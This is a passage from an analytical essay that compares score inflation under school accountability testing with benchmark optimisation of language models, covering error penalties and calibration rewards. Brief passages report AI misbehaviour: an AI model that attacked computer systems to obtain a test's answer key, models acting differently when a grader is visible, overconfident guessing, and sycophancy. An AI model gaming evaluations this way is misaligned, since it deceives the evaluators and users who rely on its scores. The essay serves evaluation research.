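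A district average can hide schools with much bigger discrepancies, whose published results mean very little. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on the old test, by about three months at most.

The reading results are less clear. Scores on the new test never recovered, and with newer norms the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990, so there is little sign that the new test's scores were inflated. The four-month fall on the old test since 1986 could mean that preparation had inflated the earlier scores or that pupils had become worse readers. A change in the pupil population is unlikely to explain the overall decline, since the share of minority pupils in the schools hardly changed on average.

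Koretz and colleagues also checked whether pupils had simply not tried on a test that didn't count. They gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Pupils' scores differed from their official results by no more than one month in all three subjects. In mathematics, the median was at the 78th percentile on both forms. If pupils had not been trying on the researchers' tests, or if teachers had drilled them on the official form's exact questions, their scores on the parallel form should have been lower.

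The match is not conclusive, because the pupils had just taken a very similar test, and the practice may have raised their scores enough to offset some loss of effort. But to produce this match by coincidence, practice would have had to cancel the other effects almost exactly in three subjects.

Another test covered the same content as the district's test but used different formats, including open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions may be harder, the researchers first calibrated the test in two other districts that did not use the district's test. After that adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the district's test.

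In Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), Koretz said there was "only one possible explanation", namely that teachers had tailored instruction closely to the test. This is the most convincing explanation for the mathematics results, because several comparisons agree and the parallel form rules out the obvious alternatives, but his claim is too strong for reading. The results also come from one grade in one district, and Koretz and colleagues called them preliminary.

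He warned in the same interview that replacing multiple choice with longer, more realistic tasks might make the problem worse. A pupil's performance on one such task is a poor guide to performance on another, and a test has room for only a few. The same is true of benchmarks made up of long projects. Each project may be worth doing, but fifty are a small sample of the work people want done.

### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

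A study like this needs a cooperative district, and one district dropped out weeks before testing because of the political risk. To study whole states, researchers can use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that gives no scores for individual pupils or schools. Each pupil answers only some of its questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one pupil could complete in a sitting.

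RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 study by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether Kentucky's large gains on its state test reflected real learning. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move the average pupil past about a quarter of all pupils. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores hardly changed over the same period.

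The stakes were higher in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate and the results counted in evaluations of teachers and principals, sometimes including their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders in 1994 with those in 1998. On the state reading test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations across ethnic groups. On NAEP, they were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. A gain of 0.49 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the earlier group to about the 69th, while a gain of 0.15 would move the pupil only to about the 56th.

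The inflation also distorted comparisons between groups. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, and officials celebrated a narrowing gap, but NAEP scores did not show it. This may be because pressure was strongest in low-scoring schools, where teachers reported more test preparation. But in the 1991 study, score changes on the old test were almost unrelated to a school's share of minority pupils, so inflation does not always follow this pattern.

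Texas released its test questions every year and wrote new ones with very similar content and format. The new questions prevented pupils from memorizing the next test, but the released ones gave teachers an excellent guide to it. Public benchmarks are in a similar position when organizers replace the questions but keep the task type.

The pupils' effort complicates these comparisons. NAEP has no consequences for them, so they may not do their best. Klein and colleagues reply that any loss of effort should be about the same from year to year, and so should not affect a comparison of gains. This seems right for NAEP. But pupils may try harder on the state test as its consequences become more serious, which would raise state scores and not NAEP scores. The state gains would then overstate learning, even if teachers had neither coached pupils nor narrowed their teaching.

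Evidence from Chicago suggests that both happen. From 1996 the city required pupils in certain grades to reach minimum scores before moving up, and put schools with many low scorers on probation. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob found that mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils made no corresponding gain on a separate, low-stakes state test. After examining individual questions, he concluded that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort.

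Chicago's teachers also changed which pupils counted toward test results, by placing more of them in special education and making some repeat a grade before the policy required it. They shifted attention away from science and social studies too. Jacob compared Chicago with other cities, which makes it hard to dismiss these changes as trends that would have happened anyway.

### Phelps's objection: high stakes or lax security

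Richard Phelps, a longtime defender of standardized testing, accepts that score inflation is real but rejects this account of its cause. His argument in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* goes back to John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who was surprised that his state kept scoring above the national average. In 1987 Cannell reported that every state scored above the national average on its elementary school tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional radio town where all the children are above average.

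Cannell suspected dishonesty. Districts could buy a test off the shelf, read the questions in advance, show them to teachers and use the same form for years. They could also give pupils extra time, and some could mark the answers themselves. Phelps complains that the best-known researchers ignored this explanation and blamed high stakes. He writes that states attached direct consequences to only one of the tests in Cannell's reports. He found in Cannell's data that inflation was greatest in low-achieving states, whether or not they had a high-stakes testing programme. He concludes that lax security causes inflation, regardless of the stakes.

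Phelps also criticizes the 1991 study because neither the district nor the tests can be identified, so others cannot check it. In the Nonpartisan Education Review, he adds that many experiments on coaching have found only modest effects, too small to explain the largest inflation. His account also implies that low-stakes tests have the loosest security, which would make them questionable as audits.

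Part of Phelps's disagreement with the other researchers is over the term "high-stakes." Some of them called a test high-stakes if newspapers reported its results. Phelps reserves the term for tests with formal consequences, such as a lost diploma or a teacher's bonus, and argues that the looser definition covers every public test. His complaint is fair, but by his own account, administrators tampered with tests that carried no formal penalty because they wanted to advertise the gains. His evidence therefore suggests that the prospect of a good reputation is enough to corrupt scores. Leaderboards offer developers the same incentive, usually along with the prospect of sales.

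Test security matters. Teachers in Texas gave the state test to their own pupils, so cheating could explain some of the gap between that test and NAEP. In New York, schools had to re-mark exams that fell just short of the pass mark, and many of those pupils then passed. The Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that this manipulation raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 21.9 percentage points. The state later stopped teachers from re-marking such exams and from marking exams from their own schools, and both reforms worked very well without any change to the stakes.

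Lax security is much less convincing as the whole explanation, and the parallel form in the 1991 study is the best evidence against it. If teachers had leaked the official questions, allowed extra time or corrected the answers, pupils should have done worse when outsiders gave them new questions of the same type. Instead, they did just as well, and their scores fell only on tests that differed in content or format, which is what reallocation and coaching would produce.

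The size of the discrepancy also suggests that cheating alone does not explain it. Averaged across schools, mathematics results in that district were nearly eight months higher on the current test than on the old one. If 5 per cent of classrooms had cheated, as in Jacob and Levitt's lower estimate for Chicago, each would have had to inflate its pupils' scores by about 16 school years to produce the whole gap. The Chicago estimate covers only serious cases, and milder cheating may have been more common, but it would have had to be very common to account for the difference.

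Jennings and Bearak's results are also hard for Phelps to explain. A teacher who plans lessons around past tests has a reason to favour standards that earned many marks in previous years, but a teacher who alters students' answer sheets has no obvious reason to favour questions on those standards. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the parallel form, because predictable topics may also be easier to teach. However, it does not depend on an audit test, so Phelps's doubts about low-stakes tests do not apply.

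His point about coaching experiments is weaker than it seems. The federal review he cites covers preparation for college entrance tests, where a course adds some practice to what pupils learned at school. It does not measure the effect of reorganizing a year of teaching around a predictable test. Modest effects from a short course do not rule out larger effects from years of teaching shifted toward tested material.

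Motive and opportunity probably combine to inflate scores. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating grew when incentives became stronger, even though it is the part of the problem that security can best prevent. Tighter security would not prevent reallocation, since teachers can see which topics came up last year without any secret information. Keeping benchmark questions private has a similar limit, since developers can still train for the task type. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed building a check for inflation into the tests.

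### Gains that a second test confirmed

Audit tests have also shown real improvement. In Texas, fourth-graders' NAEP mathematics scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, much more than in the country as a whole. Texas pupils had learned a good deal of mathematics, although the even larger gains on the state test exaggerated how much. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, however, Texas's NAEP gains were about the same as the rest of the country's or only slightly larger.

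Kentucky's fourth-graders eventually improved on NAEP too, with reading scores rising between 1994 and 1998, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999). Some doubted the gain because of how many pupils with disabilities schools had left out of the 1998 assessment. A researcher used the state's own reading test to estimate how similar pupils would have done, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Audit tests therefore need checking as well, and in this case the accountability test helped to check the NAEP result.

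These examples do not show that accountability caused the improvement, since states changed many things in the 1990s. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, provides stronger evidence of causation. It compares states where the federal law introduced school accountability for test scores with states that already had it, where the law changed relatively little. Dee and Jacob estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade NAEP mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among groups with low achievement, but none in fourth-grade reading.

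Because these gains appeared on NAEP, coaching for state tests is unlikely to explain them. Pressure on scores can evidently produce real learning as well as inflation, so it is risky to infer from an inflated benchmark score that a model has not improved. The school evidence is less informative about rivalry, because a state can demand that every school reach a certain standard, whereas only one model can lead a ranking, and none of these studies compares the two arrangements. A gain in mathematics also doesn't measure what pupils lost in science and history, where many schools shortened lessons, or in their habits as learners.

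## School accountability tests and learners' habits

Researchers have studied score inflation much more than whether testing changes pupils themselves. There is no equivalent of NAEP for motivation, so they rely on questionnaires, school records and what happens to pupils years later. This evidence is weaker than that on score inflation, and some of it suggests that pressure on schools does pupils good.

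### Motivation and love of learning

Harlen and Deakin Crick (2002), in *A systematic review of the impact of summative assessment and tests*, looked for research on how tests that grade or record learning affect pupils' motivation. They found 183 studies that seemed relevant, but only 19 addressed the question directly. Of these, three were randomized trials, ten measured outcomes with other designs, and six were descriptive studies or evaluations of how a programme worked in practice.

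The review gives most weight to the most relevant studies with the soundest methods. According to these studies, English pupils' self-esteem was unrelated to their achievement before England introduced national curriculum tests, but afterwards low achievers had lower self-esteem than high achievers. Repeated practice tests reinforced low achievers' low self-esteem. Education systems that strongly emphasised evaluation produced pupils who worked for grades and social status. This matters because pupils who learn only for a reward are unlikely to continue once they have it.

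The English result comes from comparing pupils before and after a national reform, so other changes in schools at the time may have contributed. None of the 19 studies covered every aspect of motivation. Much also depended on how teachers handled the tests. For example, pupils showed more interest and effort when feedback focused on the task. The review is reasonable evidence that testing can discourage weak pupils, but it does not show how strongly pressure on schools affects pupils in general.

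An experiment in Pakistan provides better evidence of cause and effect. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, randomly assigned 234 private schools to three ways of setting teachers' pay rises. In the control schools, every teacher got a 5 per cent rise. In the others, teachers competed with colleagues at the same school for rises of up to 10 per cent. Some of these schools ranked teachers by their pupils' progress in tests, and the rest by a manager's rating.

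Both kinds of competition raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. The gains were at least as large on questions that the school system's own exams never covered, so they probably reflect real learning. But where teachers' pay depended on test results rather than managers' ratings, pupils reported less love of learning and more of them wanted to change schools. Andrabi and Brown found no clear difference in ethical behaviour or inquisitiveness.

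The result for love of learning is fairly weak, because chance alone could produce a difference that large in up to one trial in ten. On a combined index of pupils' attitudes and social development, neither scheme differed significantly from the flat pay rise. The classroom evidence is consistent with the result for love of learning, however. In 6,800 hours of filmed lessons, teachers competing on test results yelled at pupils more and ran less pupil-centred lessons. They also spent about five times as long on test preparation as teachers in the control schools, though this was still less than 5% of the time.

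Unlike the experiments with language models, this trial separates competition from the measure that decides who wins. Teachers competed for the same pay rises under both schemes, but pupils' attitudes were worse when test results determined the winners. Among schools that used managers' ratings, pupils' social and emotional development also suffered where managers set goals centred on test scores. The choice of measure therefore seems to have mattered more than the competition. However, the managers had watched lessons and knew a teacher's work over a whole year, so their ratings are not much like a user's vote on a single answer.

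### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

In the late 1990s a Dutch charity offered teachers at 50 Kenyan primary schools prizes such as suits, tea sets and bed linen if their pupils did well in government exams. The best prizes were worth about 43 per cent of a month's salary. To discourage schools from leaving out weak pupils, the charity counted a missed exam as a very low mark. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) compared these randomly chosen schools with 50 others in the same area.

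| Outcome in the programme's second year | Difference from comparison schools |
|---|---|
| Score on the formula that decided the prizes | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Share of pupils sitting the government exams | +7 percentage points |
| Marks in the government exams | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Marks in a separate exam that earned no prizes | About zero |
| Extra test preparation sessions | +7 percentage points |
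| Teacher attendance, homework and dropout rate | No clear difference |

About two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from more pupils sitting the exams, and the rest from higher marks. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time before the programme, and the prizes did not change that. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils at their schools reported no more of it than pupils elsewhere.

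The advantage on the formula disappeared in the year after the prizes ended, when the extra pupils stopped sitting the exams. It is less clear whether the gains in learning lasted. According to *Teacher Incentives*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study, the test score gains "evaporated". In the published paper, pupils' marks were still slightly higher than those in the comparison schools, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they had kept all of their gains or none.

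One habit, guessing, seems to have spread beyond the exams that earned prizes. In preparation sessions, teachers told pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the charity's own English test, which had no consequences for anyone, pupils from the prize schools were more likely to get at least one of four hard multiple-choice questions right. Glewwe and colleagues inferred that these pupils had guessed more often, but they could not confirm it because the data do not distinguish blanks from wrong answers. If they are right, coaching for one exam made pupils guess in another where they had nothing to gain. Nobody measured whether the pupils also became more willing to bluff outside exams.

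The prizes did not measurably harm the broader outcomes. Glewwe and colleagues also discuss a similar trial in India, in which pupils improved on unfamiliar kinds of question and in subjects that earned teachers no bonus. Some of those questions were multiple-choice, so better exam technique may explain part of the improvement.

### College and earnings in Texas

If pressure on schools seriously damaged pupils as learners, it might also affect their later lives. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed nearly 890,000 pupils who entered Texas high schools in the 1990s. The state rated each school by the tenth-grade exam pass rate of its weakest group of pupils in its weakest subject.

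A school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995 to avoid the rating "Low-Performing", and the threshold rose by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next even if its pupils did not change. The researchers used this to compare year groups within the same school. They did the same for schools close to the higher rating "Recognized", whose required pass rate was between 70 and 80 per cent.

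The two kinds of pressure had opposite effects on pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade.

| Outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at about age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
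| Newly in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

Only about 10 per cent of these pupils ever attended a four-year college, so a change of nearly two percentage points is large. The loss of $748 is about 5 per cent of their average earnings. Neither kind of pressure had a clear effect on the later lives of pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams.

Deming and colleagues argue that schools chose the easiest way to a better rating. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56 per cent had passed eighth-grade mathematics. Such a school could avoid that rating only by improving results for many pupils, who went on to complete more mathematics courses. The schools close to the "Recognized" rating were smaller, and 84 per cent of their pupils had passed. They could reach it by moving a few weak pupils into special education,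 where their scores did not count. Once the researchers controlled for these transfers, the harm to weak pupils disappeared.

The study measures college attendance and earnings rather than habits, and the extra mathematics explains much of the benefit, so it does not show that pressure changed pupils' diligence. It also compares schools within one testing system, so it cannot detect an effect that all Texas schools shared. It is better evidence about when pressure leads to real improvement, which seems to happen when a school has no easier way to raise its rating. Developers near the top of a leaderboard resemble the schools close to "Recognized", because a few extra points may be enough to overtake a rival, and they can gain those points through benchmark-specific training. A developer far behind the leaders is more likely to need a better model to catch up.

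### Choosing teachers by their pupils' scores

A school district could also affect pupils' habits by choosing its teachers according to test results. The effect depends on whether the teachers who raise scores also improve behaviour. *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (Jackson, 2018) used records of ninth-graders in North Carolina to estimate how much higher each teacher's pupils scored than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. It made the same estimate for an index of behaviour, which combined absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up to tenth grade on time.

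Teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour were only weakly correlated. Jackson (2016), a draft of the paper, puts the correlation at 0.16. In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson (2019) reports that 58 per cent of the third of teachers who most improved behaviour were above average at raising scores, compared with nearly 40 per cent of the third who improved it least. If the two effects were unrelated, both figures would be 50 per cent.

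If a district kept only the 10 per cent of its teachers who raise scores most, and teachers' effects followed a bell curve, this group would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean at raising scores. As with a developer choosing among model versions, the group's expected advantage in improving behaviour is that figure multiplied by the correlation between the two effects, or 0.16 × 1.75 = 0.28 standard deviations. Nearly four in ten of the chosen teachers would be below average at improving behaviour. Teachers' effects on scores account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in their effects on behaviour (the square of the correlation), so the district would be choosing its teachers' effects on behaviour almost at random.

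The choice would be nearly random with respect to behaviour, but because the correlation is slightly positive, behaviour should improve a little. The district would lose mainly by passing over teachers who help pupils in ways the tests miss. Jackson estimates that having a teacher at the 85th percentile for improving behaviour, instead of an average one, raises a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 points for a teacher at the 85th percentile for raising scores.

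Teachers directly influence the grades and suspensions in Jackson's index, so a lenient teacher could appear to improve behaviour. Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*, reduced this problem by leaving out grades and measuring suspensions and absences in the following year, when pupils usually had a different teacher. They studied younger pupils in the same state and also found that teachers who raised scores were no more likely than others to improve behaviour.

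Rose and colleagues then linked the school data to arrest records. Teachers who raised scores had almost no effect on whether their pupils were arrested between the ages of 16 and 21. A teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour reduced pupils' later contact with the justice system by 2 to 4 per cent, depending on the measure.

Study habits were an important exception, because teachers who raised scores also tended strongly to improve them. Rose and colleagues measured these habits by the time pupils spent on homework, reading and watching television. Choosing teachers by scores would therefore favour those who improve study habits, which probably help pupils score well, but would have little effect on behaviour such as attendance.

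The same distinction should apply to language models. Choosing versions by their mathematics scores will tend to favour those that guess readily, but may have little consistent effect on how much they flatter users. Outsiders could check this only if developers published both the scores and the behaviour of the versions they rejected.

Adding more measures would help a district, but perhaps not much. Teachers' effects on scores, behaviour and study habits together explained no more than 4 per cent of the variation in their effects on later arrests.

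### How pupils differ from language models

The evidence on motivation is the hardest to apply to language models. A pupil who works for grades may lose interest in the subject, but it is unclear whether a model has any such interest. Either way, training changes what a model does, and practice can give it habits as it does pupils. The Kenyan pupils who learned to guess are therefore a closer parallel than the Pakistani pupils who lost some of their love of learning.

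Incentives also reach pupils less directly than they reach models. In Kenya, Pakistan and Texas, the rewards and penalties applied to teachers or schools and affected pupils only through their lessons. Kenyan teachers could try to win a prize without coming to work more often. Pupils also learn from their families, their friends and lessons in other subjects. Reinforcement learning acts on the model itself, often over tens of thousands of graded tasks. A model is therefore more likely to carry a habit from tests into other work, and the small effects on pupils' attitudes are only weak evidence that the effects on models will be small.

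A school has to teach the pupils it has, although some Texas schools kept a few out of their ratings. An AI developer can make dozens of versions of a model and discard all but one. If a bad habit raises scores, this selection makes the habit more likely to reach users. But the developer can also test for the habit and reject the versions that have it. It can ask two versions the same question thousands of times, which no school can do with a pupil. If it releases a bad version anyway, it can go back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Selection is therefore most dangerous when developers do not test for a habit, or when they find it and release the model anyway.

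The number of people who use a model has more effect on how much harm a bad habit can do than on how likely the model is to acquire it. Testing pressure affects pupils differently, as the English results on self-esteem suggest, and a poor teacher reaches only a few classes. When a company makes a popular chatbot worse, millions of people may meet the same fault within days. But the cost of even an expensive test for sycophancy is very small when divided among that many users, so a large developer has less excuse than a school for not checking.

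Pupils can also usually tell an exam from ordinary life by the exam hall and the question paper, so a pupil who guesses at every exam question can still admit to a friend that she doesn't know the way to the station. A model often has no such signs, because a benchmark question can look just like a request from a user. SWE-bench, for example, is made from real bug reports. This too makes habits learned for benchmarks more likely to carry over into ordinary use.

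Some models do respond to signs of a test, like the Anthropic model that attacked computer systems to get an answer key. A habit that appears only when a grader is visible could still affect people who use the model for programming, because code often has to pass automatic tests.

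## What happens when the scoring rule changes

If a scoring rule shapes behaviour, a new rule should change that behaviour in a predictable direction. Changing the rule is a stronger test than comparing two released models, because released models usually differ in many ways. The best cases keep the questions and the test takers the same and change only the score for a wrong or blank answer.

Even then, the result may be weak evidence about dispositions. A pupil who guesses because the instructions set no penalty for wrong answers may stop once the instructions change. A change in behaviour where the rule does not apply is better evidence of a habit.

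### Chile's university entrance exam

Chile's national university entrance exam used to deduct marks for wrong answers. A notice to applicants, the Council of Rectors' *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*, confirmed that from that December only right answers would count. The council had announced the change a year earlier, so applicants had time to adapt, and its practice papers explained how to calculate a score.

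In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (2020), Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski studied how the change affected men and women. Under the old rule, women skipped many more questions than men, and that gap shrank after the change. Gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

The old scores had therefore partly measured willingness to guess. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average (1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0). A candidate who can rule out even one option gains by guessing, so one who leaves such questions blank will score lower on average than an equally knowledgeable candidate who guesses.

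A laboratory experiment, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, found a similar pattern with practice questions from an American history test. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When wrong answers were penalized, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew the material as well and were just as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

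These results show that test-takers respond to a stated rule, but not that they form a lasting habit. Applicants in Chile knew the rule and had good reason to follow it, and the exam data do not show whether they became more willing to guess elsewhere. There is better evidence of a habit in Kenya, where pupils apparently guessed on a test that earned no prizes.

In *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021) tested each pupil under two scoring rules. In about 10,000 mathematics tests, a blank earned a reward on half the questions and scored the same as a wrong answer on the other half. Researchers can do the same with language models, and can repeat every question under as many rules as they like.

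### Four models and a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They wanted to know whether a scoring rule would encourage or discourage a simple method of reducing errors, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

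Each model was scored with and without this consistency check. Under a closed rubric, the prompt contained only the question. Under an open rubric, it also stated the credit for abstaining. Half credit for abstaining is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. Each pair in the table gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Penalty of 1, open rubric |
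|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the check, every model's accuracy fell under the closed rubric, and every score rose under the open one. The accuracy gains under the open rubric are small and come from a slightly different procedure. That rubric ruled out abstaining, so the models chose the better of their two answers instead.

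For every 100 questions, the check removed about 37 of GPT-5's answers, of which about 30 were wrong and 7 right. Many users would welcome that trade, but it would lower GPT-5's score by seven points on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, so ranking models by accuracy discourages it.

A penalty for errors can reverse this incentive even if the model isn't told about it. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for each error under the closed rubric, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three models' scores too. An organizer who only wants developers to adopt methods like the check could therefore change the scoring and keep the same questions.

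A model can adjust its answers to the scoring rule if the prompt states it. With the same penalty of one point and no consistency check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the rule and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46.

The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only when the answer was more than 75 per cent likely to be right, but fewer than 75 per cent of the answers each model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may have misjudged their own reliability, or judged it correctly and failed to act on it, and it is impossible to tell which from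 the scores.

Other results suggest that some models already behave differently in and out of exams. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess, so it had been declining questions it could sometimes answer correctly. GPT-5-mini, which had declined most questions under the closed rubric, declined only 1.5 per cent when told that only right answers would count, and its accuracy rose above o4-mini's. These results are hard to reconcile with Kalai and colleagues' remark that models are always in exam mode.

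Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The right threshold also depends on the question, since making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up a lift's weight limit. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but do not specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

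The experiment also did not train any models. It shows that models respond to a stated rule, and that a developer who chose methods by score would choose differently under a new rule. If the main benchmarks switched to open rubrics, developers could teach their models to follow stated penalties without changing their ordinary behaviour. Keeping some questions with an unstated penalty for errors would make that strategy less rewarding.

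### Rewards for honest confidence

A scoring rule can offer choices besides answering and abstaining. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they think are wrong and can earn credit for partial knowledge. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* also found that students left fewer blanks than under ordinary penalties for errors. A language model can express partial knowledge by stating how confident it is in its answer.

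Damani and colleagues designed a reward that scores this stated confidence as well as the answer. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The first term grows as the answer becomes more reliable, and the second is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. If an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, stating a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.20. A right-or-wrong reward averages 0.60 in either case, so the model gains nothing by stating its confidence accurately.

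The model's calibration error on the HotpotQA questions was 0.03 after training on them with this reward, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training. In mathematics, the figures were 0.10 and 0.26. Accuracy was about the same under both rewards. Calibration also improved on tasks outside the training data, where right-or-wrong rewards had made it worse.

The effect carried over to other tasks, so it is much better evidence of a changed disposition than a model's response to an instruction. But the model was fairly small, and the effect concerns a number that the model states when asked. People who never ask for it may see the same unqualified assertions as before.

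The reward does not discourage guessing either. Even an answer with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns slightly more than zero on average, provided the model reports a matching confidence. A developer who wants the model to decline such questions would have to add a reward for abstaining.

The exact formula matters too. Another common rule for scoring forecasts adds ln q to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong, where q is the model's stated confidence. An answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right would then earn about −0.30 on average, even if the model stated its confidence honestly. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

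### When correcting one bias creates another

A correction can also reduce the habit it targets and encourage another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* calls bias substitution. In its main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against a publicly available reward model. In some runs they subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

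The experiment used values of 0, 4 and 8 for λ, with four random seeds for each. With either penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, where it writes its own answers. Its results on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change.

With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change rather than reinforcement learning alone. Few of the experiments on approval had such a clear control.

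*Reward Bias Substitution* attributes the overconfidence to pressure moving from length to another trait that the reward model scores highly. Part of the overconfidence may have a simpler cause, which is that caveats add length. At λ = 8, a 12-token caveat lowers the reward by almost a full point. Working through a question also adds length, which might explain the loss of accuracy. In either case, a developer who measured only length would consider the correction a success.

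The usual checks can miss this problem. Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, most of them written by other models, but the model they then train with it may answer quite differently. For example, if few of the stored answers sound certain, the test reveals little about what will happen when the new model always sounds certain.

The paper proves that no score calculated on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution, or from an overcorrection that makes answers worse. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer. It recommends optimizing at least two models against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their answers.

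None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with this evidence. Some may have worked well, but their published results cannot show it.

### Whether later models followed the rankings

Public rankings have also changed their scoring rules, and the models released afterward might show whether developers responded. If developers had been adding length and formatting to win votes, their models' answers should have become shorter and plainer after LMSYS introduced style control in 2024.

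In April 2025, Meta advertised that its wordy experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, although the model dropped to fifth under style control. Adjusting a ranking has little influence on developers as long as they can quote the unadjusted one.

That same month, Arena announced that it would soon extend its adjustment for tone and emoji to every category of the leaderboard, which would help models with a plainer style. The announcement covers only models already in the ranking, and no comparable study covers later ones. GPT-4o began using fewer emoji in late March, before the announcement, so the change cannot have been a response to it.

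The evidence on error penalties is more suggestive. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer. Within a year of its launch, the best net score rose from slightly above zero to 54, and Google moved up Artificial Analysis's headline ranking with the more cautious Gemini 4 Argon.

The timing fits the idea that the new rule encouraged caution, but other facts do not. GPT-5-mini was already declining most SimpleQA questions before AA-Omniscience existed. Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction from Google's, starting with low hallucination rates at the test's launch and reaching about 70 per cent with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic knew of the measure, since Kalai and colleagues note that it had used a net score with a one-point penalty in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

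Developers also have other reasons to reduce errors, such as complaints from business customers. They also change their own rules at the same time, as OpenAI did when it promised sycophancy checks after the GPT-4o update. The public record therefore cannot show that a new ranking rule caused any of these changes. It also cannot show how companies would respond to tune-before-test, which its proposers tested only on models.

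An organizer could get better evidence by staggering the change, introducing a penalty for errors in law and medicine one year and in other subjects the next. If new models became more cautious mainly in law and medicine during the first year, the penalty would be the likely cause. Caution may spread between subjects, as guessing did in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison would tend to understate the effect.

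### Audit questions inside the main test

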